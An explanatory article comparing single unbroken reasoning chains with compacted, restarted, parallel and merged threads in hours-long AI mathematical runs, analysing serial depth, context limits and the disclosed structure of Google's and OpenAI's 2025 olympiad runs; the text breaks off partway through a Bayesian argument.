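# Single continuous chains versus parallel and restarted threads in hours-long mathematical runs

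## What distinguishes one long chain from parallel and restarted threads?

A reasoning model is a language model (a program that continues text) trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and may write tens of thousands of them on a hard problem. Developers now also let these models work on one mathematical problem for hours, sometimes days. Such a run may be one continuous line of reasoning, or a collection of shorter ones that a surrounding program starts in parallel, breaks off, summarises, restarts or combines.

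The arrangement matters because more attempts can solve some problems, but others require longer ones. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with Sudoku in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, so extra processors speed up the work. In a hard puzzle each blank depends on the others, so extra processors help little. A stack of easy puzzles can take as much computation as one hard puzzle, but Liu and colleagues call the stack "wide" and the hard puzzle "deep". They conjecture that answering mathematical questions is deep in general, though they grant that many particular instances may have parallel solutions. If they are right, longer dependent reasoning should bring gains, called serial-depth returns, that more parallel reasoning cannot. An hours-long run is evidence about these returns only to the extent that one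 knows how much of its reasoning was dependent.

### How a model writes a chain

The most common language models are autoregressive, which means that they produce each token from the tokens before it. Jin (2026), in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, an MIT doctoral thesis, gives the standard formula for the probability of a text of n tokens:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

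The vertical bar stands for "given". To produce token 500, the model makes one forward pass, which runs the input through all its layers once and gives a probability for every possible next token. A sampling step then picks one token and adds it to the input for token 501, so work on token 501 cannot start until token 500 exists. Writing n tokens therefore takes n steps in sequence, and more hardware does not change this. At small batch sizes, generating text this way leaves much of the hardware idle, reaching less than 20% of peak throughput according to Jin. The spare capacity makes it attractive to generate several texts at once.

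A reasoning chain is the text that a model writes while thinking. Each token in it can depend on all earlier ones, as long as they fit into the context window, the largest amount of text that the model can take into account at once. The model writes one token at a time but can read the tokens of an existing text in parallel, so a long input takes computation but does not require a separate step for each token.

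Two techniques let a model produce several tokens in one sequential step. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass and keeps those up to the first mismatch. The output follows the same probabilities as the large model's own but takes fewer of its passes. Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill in several at each step, though how many they can reliably fill at once is an open problem. For an ordinary chain, the token count is still a fair measure of the number of sequential steps, adjusted for the speed-up where the developer uses speculative decoding.

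A single written chain is a less reliable measure of the reasoning. In Jin's example, a model answers a geometry question in three steps: it reads off the coordinates, recalls the distance formula, and combines them. The model writes these steps one after another, although the first two could have come in either order or at the same time. *Multiverse* (2025) examined long chains from two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and found that such independent branches were common. Most were subtasks whose results the chain later used together. A smaller share were alternative paths, only some of which contributed.

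A chain can also grow longer without advancing the argument. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, lengthened the output of several models by adding the word "Wait" whenever they were about to stop. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, DeepSeek-V3 gave the same answer after the second "Wait" as after the first in 98.3% of cases, and in 86.7% it repeated its previous response verbatim. The length of a chain is thus an upper limit on how many dependent steps of argument it contains, and the actual number can be far smaller.

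### Five structures

A dependency graph makes the possible arrangements easier to compare. It has a dot for every token, and an arrow from one dot to another wherever the model used the first token to compute the second. A thread is one of several reasoning chains in the same run, and appears as one line of dots.

In **an unbroken chain**, every dot has arrows coming in from all the dots before it, so the longest path through the graph visits every dot. The model can still read the exact text of its earliest work at the end of the run.

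**A compacted chain** is a single chain in which a shorter summary replaces earlier text so that the model can go on working. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how the model summarises the contents of its context window as it fills up, then continues in a new window that begins with the summary. The text in the new window depends on the earlier text only through that summary, so any detail the summary omits is unavailable later unless the system stored it elsewhere.

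**A restart** begins a new chain on the same problem. If the new chain starts from nothing, the graph consists of separate lines that share only the problem statement. If it starts from notes, arrows run from the old chain to the notes and from the notes to the new chain. The graph for compaction looks the same, but there is a small practical difference. In a post on programs that build software over several hours, Anthropic distinguishes summarising a conversation in place, where the same agent continues, from clearing the window and starting a fresh agent with a handoff document. (An agent is a model that runs in a loop in which it can use tools, keep notes or exchange messages; one agent may run many chains.) Anthropic also gives a reason to prefer a fresh start with one earlier model, which tended to wrap up its work too soon when it seemed to be near the end of its window, a problem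 that compaction alone did not fix.

In **parallel sampling**, several threads start from the same problem statement and share nothing until the end. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes two stages, in which the model independently generates N outputs and a function then combines them into one answer. The function may be a majority vote, which suits problems with a numerical answer, or it may rely on a verifier, which is a model or program that judges whether a proof or step is correct. A vote is of little use for proofs, since two correct proofs rarely have the same text.

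**Merged threads** pass their results to a new thread that builds on them. Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, do this in rounds. The model writes several drafts in parallel, condenses them into a summary of limited length, and starts the next round of drafts from that summary. The summary lists agreements, contradictions, intermediate results and open subgoals. Merging can also happen inside a longer chain. In *Parallel-R1* (2025), the main chain pauses at a marker, several threads explore the difficulty, and the main chain resumes after a summary of their findings. The resumed chain can draw on the full text of the threads as well as the summary, so a merge can pass on more than a summary.

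Real systems combine these forms. A system may compact each of eight parallel threads, and it may restart a merged run from scratch if every thread has failed.

### What passes between attempts

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, write the difference between independent and linked attempts as a difference in what the model receives. Let p be the problem, zₙ the thinking in attempt n, yₙ the solution it ends with, and π the model. Independent attempts follow

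zₙ ~ π( · | p ),

where the sign ~ means "sampled from". Linked attempts follow

zₙ ~ π( · | p, Context(z₁, y₁, …, zₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁) ).

The distinction depends on how much earlier work the function called Context keeps. It may keep all earlier solutions or only the latest. Because thinking is long, Context usually drops or compresses the thinking text, and in Gu and colleagues' coding tests the remaining solution was normally 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long. The possibilities range from a restart from scratch, where Context returns nothing, to something close to an unbroken chain, where it would return every word. Restarts with notes, compaction and most merging lie in between.

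The formula also shows that a series of restarts from nothing has the same dependency graph as parallel sampling. Running the attempts one after another lets the system stop at the first success, which may save money, but the tenth attempt starts with no more information than the first. Madaan and colleagues point out that a bare request to try again risks losing useful partial results and repeating earlier mistakes.

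### Work, serial depth and wall-clock time

Three quantities describe a run, and the first two come from the theory of parallel algorithms. Work is the total number of tokens that all threads write. Serial depth is the number of tokens on the longest path of steps in which each depends on the one before. Wall-clock time is the time that passes between the start and the end of the run. (A law connects work, depth and the number of processors to the shortest possible time; it becomes important when one asks what each structure can gain.)

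Madaan and colleagues use a similar pair of measures, a total budget for all calls to the model and a sequential budget for the calls on the path to the final answer. They include tokens that the model reads, so their sequential figure is higher than a count of written tokens. *The Era of Agentic Organization* (Chi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure closer to serial depth, called "critical-path latency". In its system, a main thread hands subproblems to workers and later collects the results. When the main thread collects a result, the count uses the later of the main thread's arrival at that point and the worker's finish.

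A single slow thread can delay everything that depends on its result. Suppose the main thread writes 10,000 tokens and hands a subproblem to a worker, which writes 25,000. Meanwhile, the main thread writes 5,000 more, then waits for the result before writing a final 10,000. Work is 50,000 tokens. Depth is 10,000 + 25,000 + 10,000 = 45,000, because the main thread wrote the other 5,000 while the worker was running.

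A restart adds depth only if the new attempt uses something from the earlier one. A first attempt of 30,000 tokens has work and depth of 30,000. A second attempt of the same length that starts from nothing brings work to 60,000 but leaves depth at 30,000, because it doesn't build on the first. If the first attempt then writes 2,000 tokens of notes and the second starts from them, work and depth both come to 62,000. The second attempt gets only what is in the notes, but in mathematics this can be enough. A lemma takes one line to state even if its proof took 20,000 tokens to find, and the next chain can use the statement without the proof. If the notes leave the lemma out, the next chain has to find it again, and the 62,000 tokens include the same discovery twice.

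A note that recorded only the first attempt's failure would also join the two chains and push the depth count past 60,000, although it would give the second attempt almost nothing to build on. Depth figures for runs with summaries or notes therefore mean little without the size and content of what was passed on.

Now take a larger run with merging. Eight threads write 30,000 tokens each in each of three rounds. After the first round and again after the second, the model condenses all eight threads into a summary of 2,000 tokens, from which the next eight start. The summary length is realistic: Anthropic mentions 1,000 to 2,000 tokens as a common size for what a subordinate agent returns after using tens of thousands. Leaving aside the final choice among the last eight results,

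work = 3 × 8 × 30,000 + 2 × 2,000 = 724,000 tokens,

depth = 3 × 30,000 + 2 × 2,000 = 94,000 tokens.

An unbroken chain with the same total work has a depth of 724,000 tokens, nearly eight times that of the merged run. Using sixteen threads per round instead of eight would add 720,000 tokens of work to the merged run without increasing its depth. A fourth round would add 242,000 tokens of work and 32,000 of depth. Each summary also has to keep what matters from 240,000 tokens in 2,000, a reduction of 120 to 1.

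Each of the other forms can use the same budget, give or take 4,000 tokens. The times below assume that each thread writes 100 tokens a second and that there is enough hardware to run all simultaneous threads at full speed.

| Structure | Work (tokens) | Serial depth (tokens) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unbroken chain | 724,000 | 724,000 | 2 hours |
| 24 stretches of 28,250 tokens, joined by 23 summaries or notes of 2,000 | 724,000 | 724,000, through narrow channels | 2 hours |
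| 24 restarts from nothing, one after another, 30,000 tokens each | 720,000 | 30,000 | 2 hours |
| 24 parallel threads of 30,000 tokens | 720,000 | 30,000 | 5 minutes |
| Eight merged threads in three rounds | 724,000 | 94,000, through narrow channels | 16 minutes |

### Why "it thought for hours" fits all five

Three of the runs in the table take two hours, but their depths range from 30,000 to 724,000 tokens. The two faster arrangements can last just as long. A developer with more money can let every parallel thread run for two hours, or go through more than twenty merged rounds. A developer with less hardware can run the 24 parallel threads a few at a time. At a known writing speed, the length of a run sets a maximum depth but no minimum. At 100 tokens a second, two hours leave room for 720,000 tokens in sequence.

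Agents may spend part of a run on something other than writing. In one experiment Anthropic describes, one agent designed web pages and another operated each page in a browser before criticising the design. Each design went through 5 to 15 of these cycles, and full runs took up to four hours, including the time spent clicking through pages and taking screenshots. Similarly, no chain gets longer while a mathematical agent runs calculations or waits for a proof checker, though these can add hours to a run.

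The word "continuous" does not settle whether a run was one unbroken chain, because its context may have been summarised along the way. Anthropic's *Compaction*, a page of technical documentation, recommends automatic summarising for long-running conversations and agents, so it can happen in the background of what looks to the user like one conversation. In a post on building software, Anthropic says that its agents ran as "one continuous session across the whole build", with automatic compaction handling the growing context.

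## Can one unbroken chain fill several hours?

Whether one chain can run unbroken for several hours depends mainly on how fast the model writes and how much text fits into its context window. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students have two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. If an AI system uses a whole session, or 16,200 seconds, a chain that grows by 50 tokens a second reaches 810,000 tokens, and one that grows by 100 tokens a second reaches 1.62 million.

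### Speed, window size and output limits

According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produces 52.8 tokens a second, and its fast mode is about 2.5 times as fast. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78.1 tokens a second for the August 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the flagship model of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. At these speeds, a full session would produce about 855,000 tokens for Opus 5 in standard mode, 1.27 million for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 2.1 million for Opus 5 in fast mode.

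Some models from 2025 are faster still. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), a ranking that uses measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists GPT-5 Codex at 195 tokens a second and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 197. Either would write more than three million tokens in a session. But GPT-5 Codex is a coding model and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a low-cost one, so their speeds are a poor guide to how fast a laboratory's experimental mathematics model would run.

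Developers publish two limits on length, the context window and the maximum output. The maximum output applies to a single response, including the thinking. The table shows how long a model would take to reach each limit if it wrote without pause. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's *Models overview*, and the GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The figures for the two Gemini models come from Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). The DeepSeek figures come from the article on its August release.

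| Model | Year | Context window (tokens) | Maximum output (tokens) | Output limit reached at 50 / 100 tokens a second | Window full at 50 / 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 200,000 | 32,000 | 11 min / 5 min | 1 h 7 min / 33 min |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 1,048,576 | 65,536 | 22 min / 11 min | 5 h 50 min / 2 h 55 min |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 2025 | 1 million | 192,000 | 1 h 4 min / 32 min | 5 h 33 min / 2 h 47 min |
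| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1 million | 384,000 | 2 h 8 min / 1 h 4 min | 5 h 33 min / 2 h 47 min |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 1 million | 128,000 | 43 min / 21 min | 5 h 33 min / 2 h 47 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | 43 min / 21 min | 5 h 50 min / 2 h 55 min |

Google's models already had context windows of about a million tokens in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 400,000 at the end of that year, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*, but by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also had windows of about a million. Output limits remained much lower until Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Google raised that model's output limit to a million tokens, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、新AI「Gemini 4 Argon」発表、出力100万トークンへ拡大* (2026). A single response of that length could last a whole olympiad session if the model wrote no faster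 than 62 tokens a second.

A chain can continue past a low output limit if the program around the model sends back the unfinished text, along with all the earlier reasoning, and asks for more. With GPT-6 Astra's output limit, a chain of 810,000 tokens would take seven responses. The context window is a stricter limit because the program cannot extend it this way.

All of these figures are for products, and a laboratory can run a research model under other settings. TechTarget's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think explained* says the public version of Deep Think answers in minutes and gives up some of the hours-long reasoning of the related model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO. Deep Think also pursues several lines of thought at once, and Google does not specify whether the 192,000-token limit applies to each line or to all of them together.

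A model may also accept far more text than it has learned to reason over. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* gives its reasoning model's maximum context as 256,000 tokens just before reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model practises on problems and receives feedback on its answers. Unless Microsoft extended the window later, no chain in that practice was longer than 256,000 tokens, which takes 43 minutes to write at 100 tokens a second. A chain of 810,000 tokens would be more than three times that length. OpenAI's and Anthropic's model pages do not give training lengths. These lengths matter because a model that continues past its usual stopping point may gain little, as when Wu's models mostly repeated their earlier answers.

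### Why long chains are expensive

Most of the extra cost comes from attention, the operation by which a language model uses earlier text. For every token, each attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The layer compares the query of token t with the keys of all tokens up to t, turns the results into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values:

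aₜᵢ = exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ · kⱼ / √d)

resultₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ

Here aₜᵢ is the weight that token t gives to token i, d is the length of the lists, and both sums run from the first token to token t. Token 500 needs 500 comparisons, and token 800,000 needs 800,000. A chain of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 in total, or about 5 billion for 100,000 tokens and 328 billion for 810,000. The longer chain has about eight times as many tokens but needs 66 times as many comparisons. Eight equal, separate chains with the same total length would need about an eighth as many. Other parts of the model do the same amount of work for every token, so total computation rises less steeply than the number of comparisons.

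The model also has to keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, since computing them again for each new token would be far slower. Microsoft AI publishes enough detail about its model to calculate how much memory this takes. Each layer keeps 8 keys and 8 values per token, and each consists of 128 numbers. That makes 2,048 numbers, or 4,096 bytes if each number takes two bytes. The model has 78 layers, but only one in six uses the whole text. The others use only the last 512 tokens, which Microsoft chose partly to save memory. The 13 layers that use the whole text need 13 × 4,096 = 53,248 bytes per token, or 13.6 gigabytes for a chain of 256,000 tokens. If all 78 layers used the whole text, the same chain would need 82 gigabytes. For a chain of 810,000 tokens, the two designs would need 43 and 259 gigabytes. This memory is occupied for as long as the chain runs, and the hardware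 has to read from it for every new token.

For requests with more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI charges twice the usual input price for GPT-6 Astra and 1.5 times the usual output price. The output for an 810,000-token chain would cost between $40.50 and $60.75, plus the charge for rereading earlier text with each request. At the listed rate for Claude Fable 5.2, the output would cost $32.40. A laboratory could easily afford one such chain, but running thousands would be expensive.

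A long chain may also become less accurate as it grows. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends keeping the active context small because "response quality degrades as a conversation grows", and elsewhere Anthropic explains that models struggle to stay focused across a long history. Neither page quantifies the loss, and the advice is for conversations and agents in general, which often accumulate old tool results that no longer matter. In a long proof attempt, the model may still need a lemma from the first hour in the fourth. The advice is a reason to doubt that a chain stays equally good throughout a million-token window, but it doesn't establish the length at which a mathematical chain begins to get worse.

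### How products compact a chain

Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer compaction as a built-in service. In OpenAI's automatic version, the developer sets a token threshold (200,000 in the code examples). According to OpenAI, when the context exceeds this threshold, the server pauses the model and runs a compaction pass. It then adds an encrypted "compaction item" to the same output stream, removes earlier material from the context and lets the model continue. A single response can therefore contain text from before and after a compaction.

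According to OpenAI, the item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" in fewer tokens and is not meant for humans to read. A developer can also send the whole context to a separate compaction service, which returns a shorter context containing the encrypted item and possibly some of the original items. In either case, people outside OpenAI cannot read the encrypted item to check whether a particular lemma survived.

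Anthropic's automatic version produces a readable summary. By default it runs once the input exceeds 150,000 tokens, and developers can lower that threshold to 50,000. The server puts the model's summary in a special block and, on later requests, drops everything before that block. The default instructions are to record anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." A developer can replace these instructions, for example with a request to state every proved lemma in full. The application can also pause after the summary and restore recent messages word for word.

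By November 2026 Anthropic was recommending a newer version in which the application decides when to compact. Anthropic lists two advantages for long runs. First, the application can summarize just the older part of the conversation and keep the latest turns intact, along with their thinking on some models. Second, it can request the summary in the background while the model keeps working and insert it when ready, so compaction need not add to the wall-clock time. In a programming guide, Anthropic suggests compacting at natural boundaries, such as after a certain number of customer tickets. In mathematics, the completion of a lemma would be a similar boundary.

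A system can also shorten the context without summarizing it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes rules that delete old tool results or the thinking from earlier turns before the text reaches the model. The visible conversation may look complete even though the model can no longer read the reasoning behind it.

Developers can choose the threshold, so compaction often happens long before the window is full. At 52.8 tokens a second, a model reaches Anthropic's default threshold after about 47 minutes. In a session-long run made up of many short steps, compaction would happen about five times. The UK AI Security Institute's guide to Inspect, its software for testing models, gives a default threshold of 90% of the window. With a million-token window, the same run would end at 855,000 tokens without any compaction. Depending on the threshold, the same model running for the same number of hours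 could therefore produce either one unbroken chain or six stretches joined by summaries.

### How many hours fit into one chain

A simple formula gives the longest time T that a chain can run before it fills the window:

T = (W − R) / (u · s)

How long an unbroken chain can run depends on the size of the window, the amount of text the model reads but does not write (such as the problem and tool results), its writing speed, and the share of the time it spends writing. If the model writes all the time and reads almost nothing, a 4.5-hour chain fits into a million-token window at speeds of up to 62 tokens a second. The maximum is 25 tokens a second with a 400,000-token window and 12 with a 200,000-token window. So in 2025 a single chain could last a whole session at moderate speed in a window as large as Google's, but in a 200,000-token window the model would have had to write unusually slowly.

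These figures assume that one chain uses the whole session. If a system instead starts a new chain for each of the three problems and spends an hour and a half on each, every chain is 270,000 tokens long at 50 tokens a second, or 540,000 at 100. Both lengths fit comfortably into a million-token window.

Pauses stretch the time further. A request may wait for free hardware, especially under OpenAI's Batch and Flex options, which are half the price but slower. Google warns of "occasional slowness or timeout issues" with Deep Think. Generation can also slow as a chain grows, because each new token takes more attention computation. Tool calls also lengthen a run, but their results take up space in the window. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second for half the time and reads 100,000 tokens of problem text and tool results. A million-token window then lasts (1,000,000 − 100,000) / (0.5 × 100)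 = 18,000 seconds, or five hours, compared with 2 hours 47 minutes if the model filled the whole window by writing without pause.

An unbroken chain lasting a day or more is hard to fit into published context windows. To fit 24 hours into a million-token window, a model would have to average less than 12 tokens a second, including pauses. At a steady 50 tokens a second, it would write 4.32 million tokens and need at least four compactions or restarts.

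## What have Google and OpenAI disclosed about their olympiad runs?

An advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental reasoning model from OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the IMO in July 2025, scoring 35 out of 42 points. They were the first AI systems to reach a gold-medal score at the competition, according to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025).

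Google entered officially, and IMO coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria as the students' work (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI did not enter, but tested its model on the problems itself and hired former IMO medallists to grade the proofs, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). In both cases the graders judged only the proofs. According to a note under Google's announcement, the IMO's review does not cover the system or the process behind the solutions. All public information about the structure of the two runs therefore comes from the companies.

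OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access, according to Alexander Wei of OpenAI, whose announcement is quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. The blogger Simon Willison reports the same of Google's model. The runs therefore had no pauses for calculations or proof checkers, so elapsed time is a better guide to how long a chain could have been than it is for most agents.

### Google's Deep Think

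Google has stated that its run was not a single chain. Luong and Lockhart credit the result partly to "parallel thinking", which lets the model explore and combine several possible solutions "rather than pursuing a single, linear chain of thought". "Combine" is vague and could loosely describe even a majority vote among threads. Google gives more detail in *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, which accompanied a public release in August 2025. It says the model generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them "over time" before settling on an answer. A vote at the end cannot revise an idea, so some later reasoning in the released version built on the results of earlier threads. Google calls that version a variation of the olympiad model, so the same was probably true at the IMO.

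Google has not explained what starts a new thread. A program outside the model could launch a fixed number of them, or the model could branch partway through a chain, as in *Parallel-R1*. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family, suggests branching within the chain. It says Deep Think "naturally blends in parallel thinking techniques during response generation", which fits branching better than a program that sends the same problem to a model several times. But the report covers a version that Google gave to testers in June 2025, and the olympiad version may have worked differently.

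The threads themselves may have been long. Jack Rae, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told a conference of AI engineers that Deep Think explores deeper chains as well as "parallel chains of thought that can integrate with each other", according to TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think*. He was describing the general design and gave no lengths, but his remark does not fit a system that picks the best of many ordinary-length answers.

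The olympiad version, which Google says "takes hours to reason about complex math problems", also did better than the faster August release, which reached only bronze level on the same problems in Google's own tests. The gap between gold and bronze may not reflect longer thinking alone, because the two versions may also differ in their training and Google does not say how it made the release faster. Shorter threads or fewer rounds of merging would have reduced serial depth. Fewer threads would have reduced work, and perhaps waiting time on busy hardware, but not depth.

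Luong and Lockhart mention other changes that make the result harder to attribute to any one cause. Google trained the olympiad version with new reinforcement learning techniques that draw on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. It also gave the model access to a curated collection of good solutions and added general hints on IMO problems to its instructions. If the model read those solutions during the run, they left less of the context window for reasoning.

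### OpenAI's experimental model

OpenAI's researchers said most about their run in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The guests were Wei and his colleagues Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown. When the interviewer, Sonya Huang, asked what role multi-agent systems had played, Brown first mentioned that the model thought for a very long time and had made progress on tasks whose results are hard to verify. Then he said that "this also involved scaling up parallel compute" and that there was "a multi-agent component to that". He said the team probably couldn't go into much detail about the exact techniques. He did confirm that this was one way in which they had scaled up test-time compute for the IMO. (Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a problem, as opposed to during its training.)

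So OpenAI's run had parallel threads too. Brown mentioned "parallel compute" in answer to a question about multi-agent systems, so he probably didn't mean only that the system worked on three problems at once. He also distinguished parallel compute from thinking time, and listed techniques for both among the general-purpose methods the team had used. OpenAI therefore increased both, but it has not said by how much.

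It is less clear what the agents did. They may have exchanged partial results or criticised one another's proofs, or they may have worked separately until a final step chose one proof. People use "multi-agent" for all of these. The serial depth could be much greater than the length of any one agent's chain only if the agents exchanged results.

Some of the times mentioned in the interview are easy to mistake for the length of one chain. The statement that models had progressed from reasoning for a tenth of a minute to about a hundred minutes came from Huang, and the phrase "from seconds to hours" comes from Sequoia Capital's written summary. Wei's figure of an hour and a half per problem was the average time available to human contestants. Brown mentioned an hour and a half of model thinking as an example of a test that researchers can still run without much delay. He recalled that, for the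 olympiad run itself, the team entered the first day's problems at about one in the morning, and he went to bed rather than wait four and a half hours for the output.

Even the maximum depth per problem is uncertain, because the researchers did not say whether the system worked on all three problems in a session at once or divided the time among them.

Brown also said that if a model thinks for a month, testing it also takes a month, which slows research. This suggests that he had long serial reasoning in mind, because the delay is unavoidable only when later steps depend on earlier ones. But he was speaking of future models, and a run with many rounds of merging would be just as hard to speed up.

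Wei and Hsu watched the first session, and Wei read the model's partial progress as it appeared. According to Brown, the model often writes "good" when it seems sure of a solution and uses many question marks when it doesn't. Hsu said they often saw remarks such as "Seems hard" on problem six, which the model failed to solve. These could have come from one chain that kept getting stuck or from many threads that each got stuck once. The system eventually returned "No answer", which could mean that a single chain gave up or that a verifier rejected every proof the threads produced.

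Hsu also said that the team used a lot of compute on problem six, which the system failed to solve. Wei described the problem as having a great many possible approaches and a very narrow path to a proof, and thought that models were better at problems that require many smaller steps. More computation was not enough in this case, but the failure is not evidence against either longer threads or additional ones, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the system divided the computation between them.

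### What the two companies leave open

The table sorts the public statements by how directly they describe the structure of the olympiad runs.

| Feature | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Disclosed: hours, within the 4.5-hour limit | Disclosed: sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Parallel threads | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Combining the threads' results | Disclosed | Hinted: "a multi-agent component" |
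| Long individual threads | Hinted: Rae's remark on deeper chains | Hinted: Brown's remark on long thinking |
| Several rounds of merging | Hinted: ideas combined "over time" | Unknown |
| Number of threads | Unknown | Unknown |
| Length of each thread | Unknown | Unknown |
| Compaction or restarts | Unknown | Unknown |
| How the system chose the final proof | Unknown | Unknown |

Without the missing numbers, Google's description fits runs with very different longest stretches of unbroken reasoning. Suppose Deep Think spent a whole session on one problem with eight threads, each writing 50 tokens a second. Each thread might have written 800,000 tokens before a final thread used 10,000 more to combine the results. Or Deep Think might have merged the threads after every 30,000 tokens, for 27 rounds. Both runs have a serial depth of 810,000 tokens and nearly the same total work, at 6.4 and 6.5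 million tokens, but the longest unbroken stretch is 800,000 tokens in the first and 30,000 in the second.

The context window puts a limit on some combinations. If a new thread is to read everything that N earlier threads of length L have written, then

N · L ≤ W,

where W is the size of the window. With eight threads and a window of a million tokens, each thread can write at most 125,000 tokens before the merge, which takes about 42 minutes at 50 tokens a second. With two threads, the limit is 500,000 tokens, or 2 hours 47 minutes. Eight threads of 800,000 tokens would produce 6.4 million tokens, far more than the final thread could read. It would have to work from summaries or finished solutions.

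Google has not published the size of the olympiad version's context window, but the released version has a window of a million tokens. If the olympiad version had the same window and ran eight or more threads for hours, it must have either merged them at least every 42 minutes or passed on only part of their reasoning.

### Later versions of Deep Think and the 2026 olympiad

In later publications, Google disclosed a little more about how Deep Think combines breadth with depth. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) report using an internal version of Deep Think on research problems, mostly in theoretical computer science. They say that similar models took part in the IMO and describe parallel thinking in almost the same words as Luong and Lockhart. They also liken the approach to tree search, in which a system explores several branches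 of a proof. To increase reasoning depth, they added "a long linear chain of interactive verification calls" at the output.

This chain of calls may be newer than the olympiad run. The paragraph that mentions it otherwise closely follows Google's 2025 announcement, which has the remark about hints and tips in the same place. But the announcement was short and could have left the chain out. Woodruff and colleagues do not say how many calls the chain contained or what each call received from the one before. If each call received only the current proof and the latest criticism, the chain would add serial depth, but little information would pass between calls. Human experts also took part in the checking, so the process was not fully automatic.

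A diagram of the same system shows broad exploration, then deep reasoning, and finally a long series of checks by programs and people. Google's developers evidently did not expect parallel exploration alone to provide enough depth. The diagram has no scale, so it doesn't show how much of the computation went into each stage.

*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) plots score against computation for the gold-medal version of July 2025 and a version from January 2026. The test is IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a set of olympiad-level proof problems, and human experts graded the answers. Both versions improve steadily as computation increases on a logarithmic scale. The newer version is consistently better and reaches about 90%. On a set of PhD-level exercises, its score rises less evenly, from zero to about 38%.

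The horizontal axis of these curves gives only total inference-time compute, which increases whether a system runs more threads, longer threads or more rounds of merging, so the curves are not evidence for longer thinking specifically. On the same chart, Aletheia, a research agent that Google built on Deep Think, scored slightly higher than the January version with less compute, so how a run is organised can matter as much as how much compute it uses.

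Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* says that the newer model uses "advanced parallel reasoning" to explore several hypotheses at once and builds on the variants that reached gold standard in 2025. It doesn't give the number of threads or their length.

The first perfect scores by AI models at the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai came from companies other than Google and OpenAI. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Chinese social media company RedNote scored 42 out of 42 with a model called dots-note-3.0. Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). RedNote said the rules prohibited human intervention during the test and that it submitted its solutions to the organisers for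 grading. Neither article mentions an official entry by Google or OpenAI, but both articles were published within days of the competition, and InternetUA noted that other laboratories might still announce results.

InternetUA describes an unofficial test in which Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Das reported that all four scored 42. The article does not report how long the models worked or whether they used several threads. The scores show how much the models improved in a year, but not which kind of run produced the improvement.

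In July, RedNote promised to open-source dots-note-3.0 "in the near future". If it does, outsiders could measure how long the model's chains become on olympiad problems. To reconstruct the olympiad run, they would also need any program RedNote used to start, compare or merge threads.

### What a finished proof reveals about the run

Both companies published their 2025 proofs. IMO president Gregor Dolinar said the graders found Google's solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow, while Wei called the style of OpenAI's outputs "a little atrocious". One possible explanation is that a final thread combined and edited the work of Google's other threads, whereas OpenAI's proofs came straight from the end of one long chain.

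Bayes' rule shows what this argument would need. Let M stand for a run with merged threads and C for a run with one unbroken chain. After reading a proof, one should judge their relative odds as

P(M | proof) / P(C | proof) = [P(M) / P(C)] · [P(proof | M) / P(proof | C)].

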